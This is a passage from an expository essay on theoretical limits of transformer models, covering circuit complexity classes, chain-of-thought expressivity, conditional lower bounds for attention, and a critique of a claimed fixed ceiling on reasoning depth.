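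A circuit class describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. If input length is capped, a large enough lookup table can solve any problem, and the table's size counts as a constant. Strictly speaking, then, the theorem rules out nothing for a model with a fixed context window. It matters in practice only if handling inputs of realistic length would require an unrealistically large model.

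For the cups it would not. Write each rearrangement as a 5 by 5 table *A*, with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if it moves the cup in place *i* to place *j*. The combined effect of *A* followed by *B* is

$$C_{ik} = \sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(A_{ij} + B_{jk} - 1),$$

because each term is 1 if both entries are 1 and 0 otherwise. This takes 125 neurons, plus a few dozen to erase the old tables from the stream. In the first block, each position attends to the one before it and combines the two rearrangements. In the second block it looks two positions back, then four, then eight. After *L* blocks, the last position contains the combined effect of the last $2^L$ tokens, so 20 blocks are enough for a million rearrangements.

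Many current models have more than 20 blocks and are far wider than this construction needs. The construction's attention heads must pick out a position at an exact distance, which is possible for any fixed maximum length. Training might not find these weights, but the limit on expressivity does not prevent a model of ordinary size from tracking the cups at any input length it is likely to be given.

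One version of the limit does not depend on any conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if a transformer uses the same number of bits per number however long the input is, it can compute only functions in AC0, which provably does not include majority. No steering vector or fine-tuning can make such a model decide correctly, at every length, whether most of its input tokens are 1. The cause is rounding. With 16 binary places, for example, equal attention weights over more than 131,072 tokens all round to zero. Real models store numbers in a floating-point format that can represent much smaller weights, so this rounding problem starts at far greater lengths.

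### Writing out intermediate steps

A model that writes text runs all its layers again for every token, so it can track the cups by writing down their order after each rearrangement. Each step then depends only on the last order written and the next input token, however long the sequence is. The fine-tuned Qwen model in the state-tracking study of steering wrote out its states this way.

The gain depends on how many tokens the model may write before it answers. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results for transformers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length *n*:

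| Intermediate tokens | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only functions in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | Everything computable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The second and third rows assume idealised attention, which averages equally over the highest-scoring positions. The proofs of the stronger results make the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer has no tape, so it writes each step of the machine into its own text. To find the next symbol to read, it adds up all the machine's past movements to get its current place on the tape, looks for the last step at which the machine was there, and reads what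 the machine wrote at that step.

An intervention that cannot add depth to a single pass can still add depth to the whole response by making the model write more before its final answer. A prompt to show its working can do this. A steering vector that makes "Step" more likely as the first word, like the one trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for mathematics, can in principle do the same. The TC0 argument then no longer applies, even though each pass is still in TC0. It does apply when a developer forces the model to answer immediately or allows it only a few tokens first.

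### What is still unproved

The claim about the cups also requires that TC0 and NC1 are different classes, and nobody seems to have proved this. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta described it as an open question whether TC0 equals even PTIME, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. NC1 lies inside PTIME, so a proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would also have shown that TC0 is smaller than PTIME.

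The status of such questions can now change within weeks. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by 7 October, and none of their titles mentions a separation of TC0 from NC1. Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic and OpenAI both proved, on the same day in late November, that VP and VNP are different. Complexity theorists had worked on this algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, so it does not settle what constant-depth circuits of majority gates can compute.

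The limit on tracking cups holds only if TC0 and NC1 differ, which has not been proved. If they are equal, the limit disappears, because, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers whose width may grow polynomially can compute everything in TC0. The theorem that transformers can compute only what is in TC0 holds in either case.

### A hypothesis that failed and a bound that needs none

The premise behind lower bounds on the time needed to compute attention no longer holds. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so its running time grows with the square of the input length. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that an algorithm can closely approximate the result in almost linear time if the entries of the query, key and value matrices are small enough. If the entries may be somewhat larger, no algorithm can do so in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$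 for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, provided that the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true.

SETH fell together with the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), ETH states that solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes time $2^{cn}$ for some constant *c* above zero. Apart from a factor that is polynomial in the size of the input, OpenAI's algorithm needs at most $2^{g(n)}$ steps, with

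$$g(n) = C\,n \cdot \frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

for some constant *C*. The fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so $g(n)$ eventually falls below *cn* for every *c*, which contradicts ETH. An internal Claude model found another such algorithm, which Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents with a formalisation in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

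Alman and Song's fast algorithm is unaffected. Their result ruling out a fast algorithm in other cases is no longer supported, though it may still be true. They used SETH only to show that a nearest-neighbour search problem is hard, so one could assume that hardness directly and keep the conclusion.

This repair is harder to trust than it would have been a year earlier. Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how two other widely used hardness assumptions failed in the same month. The first was that finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of *n* numbers cannot be done in substantially fewer than $n^2$ steps. Anthropic found an algorithm that takes $O(n^{1.9992})$. The second was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network takes about $n^3$ steps, and the new exponent is 2.9995. Gasarch suggests retreating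 to weaker conjectures, such as the first problem needing at least about $n^{1.5}$ steps, but jokes that these may last only until an AI finds an exponent of 1.499999.

Such refutations can have almost no practical effect. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1%, before counting the constant factors that usually make such algorithms slower. According to Szeider, OpenAI's SAT algorithm is only an exhaustive search for inputs with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. The conditional bounds on attention had equally little bearing on practice, because even if true, they would allow an algorithm a thousand times faster than the standard one, as long as its running time still grew with the square of the input length.

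*Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a bound that does not depend on any conjecture. The bound applies to tasks like the following. A prompt contains tables listing everyone's boss, every boss's doctor and every doctor's landlord, followed by the question of who is the landlord of the doctor of Ann's boss. A text-generating transformer with *L* layers cannot answer all such questions with *L* suitably arranged tables unless its width grows as some power of the input length. Adding one layer or writing out the intermediate answers makes the task exponentially easier.

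The theorem covers all weights, so it also applies to any steered, edited or fine-tuned version of the model. The proof relies on each position attending only to itself and earlier positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a comparable bound for transformers that attend in both directions would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough.

The relevant width for this bound is the product of the number of heads, the number of dimensions and the bits of precision. With 32 heads, 4,096 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, that is about two million, which is more than the length of nearly any input. Even a width requirement proportional to the input length would therefore exclude very little for models of realistic size. The bound does not depend on a conjecture, but like the limit from TC0, it mostly concerns inputs far longer than those people use.

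### The claim of a fixed reasoning depth

Guo claims that reasoning has a ceiling of 19 to 31 steps that no fine-tuning can raise. Other results of this kind never give a number as small as thirty.

Guo states the formula for the critical depth as a theorem, along with the claim that training cannot change it. The proposed mechanism is that each reasoning step can move only a limited amount of information through the residual stream, and that the architecture alone sets this limit. The range and the small gain from fine-tuning are measurements. The range comes from twelve architectures, with correlations between models from the low 80s to the low 90s in percent.

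The claim cannot be true for all tasks and all weights. The construction for the five cups handles a million steps in one pass through 20 blocks. An adapter of high enough rank can turn any weight matrix into any other of the same size, so it could install that construction in a model with suitable dimensions. A fixed ceiling is even harder to defend if the model may write out its steps, because the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect show that every problem solvable in polynomial time can be solved by some transformer of constant depth, however many steps that takes. The precision these transformers need grows slowly with the input, and going from 30 steps to 1,000 adds only about five bits. A valid theorem must therefore cover a narrower set of tasks or rest on a further assumption about how models reason.

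The proposed mechanism does not supply such an assumption. A limit on how much information each step can move limits the number of steps only if the amount to be moved keeps growing. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so recording the current one takes less than seven bits, however many times the cups have been rearranged.

Accumulating errors would be a simpler explanation for a decline with depth. If a model has a 2% chance of getting each step wrong, independently of the others, it completes 31 steps without error 53% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, it succeeds 97% of the time, and its success rate falls to 50% only after 693 steps. If this explanation is right, the horizon depends on the error rate, which training can change. Like Guo's editing budget, these figures depend on an assumption about how errors combine.

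Independent errors would make accuracy fall exponentially, but Guo reports a faster decline past the horizon, so something else must also be lowering accuracy. Errors may become more frequent as the text grows longer. It is hard to tell from the twelve architectures whether their shape is the cause, because larger models usually differ from smaller ones in training as well as in depth and width. A formula based on depth and width can therefore fit the data even if training is responsible. Comparing models with the same shape but very different training would be a better test, since Guo predicts that they have the same horizon.

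Guo also proves, without relying on any conjecture, that a certain kind of constant-depth circuit with polynomially many gates cannot compute modular exponentiation (raising a number to a power and taking the remainder after division). These circuits can count their inputs modulo a prime but have no majority gates, and a classical theorem shows that they cannot compute majority. The result does not carry over to transformers because attention can compute majority, given enough precision. Guo describes it only as progress towards a conjecture about transformers.

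AI models have recently completed long tasks that are hard to reconcile with a practical limit of about thirty steps. Guo's examples of reasoning models that tool-using systems outperform, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were both released in 2025. Claude's refutation of ETH in October 2026 required a new algorithm and a proof that it works, which surely involves far more than 31 steps that depend on one another. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, and that AI was a long way from filling in the details of a research paper's proofs. Less than five years later, AI models were finding the proofs themselves.

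Such results do not test Guo's claim directly, because a system that writes at length and has a computer check its proofs can catch errors that a single unaided chain of reasoning would carry forward.
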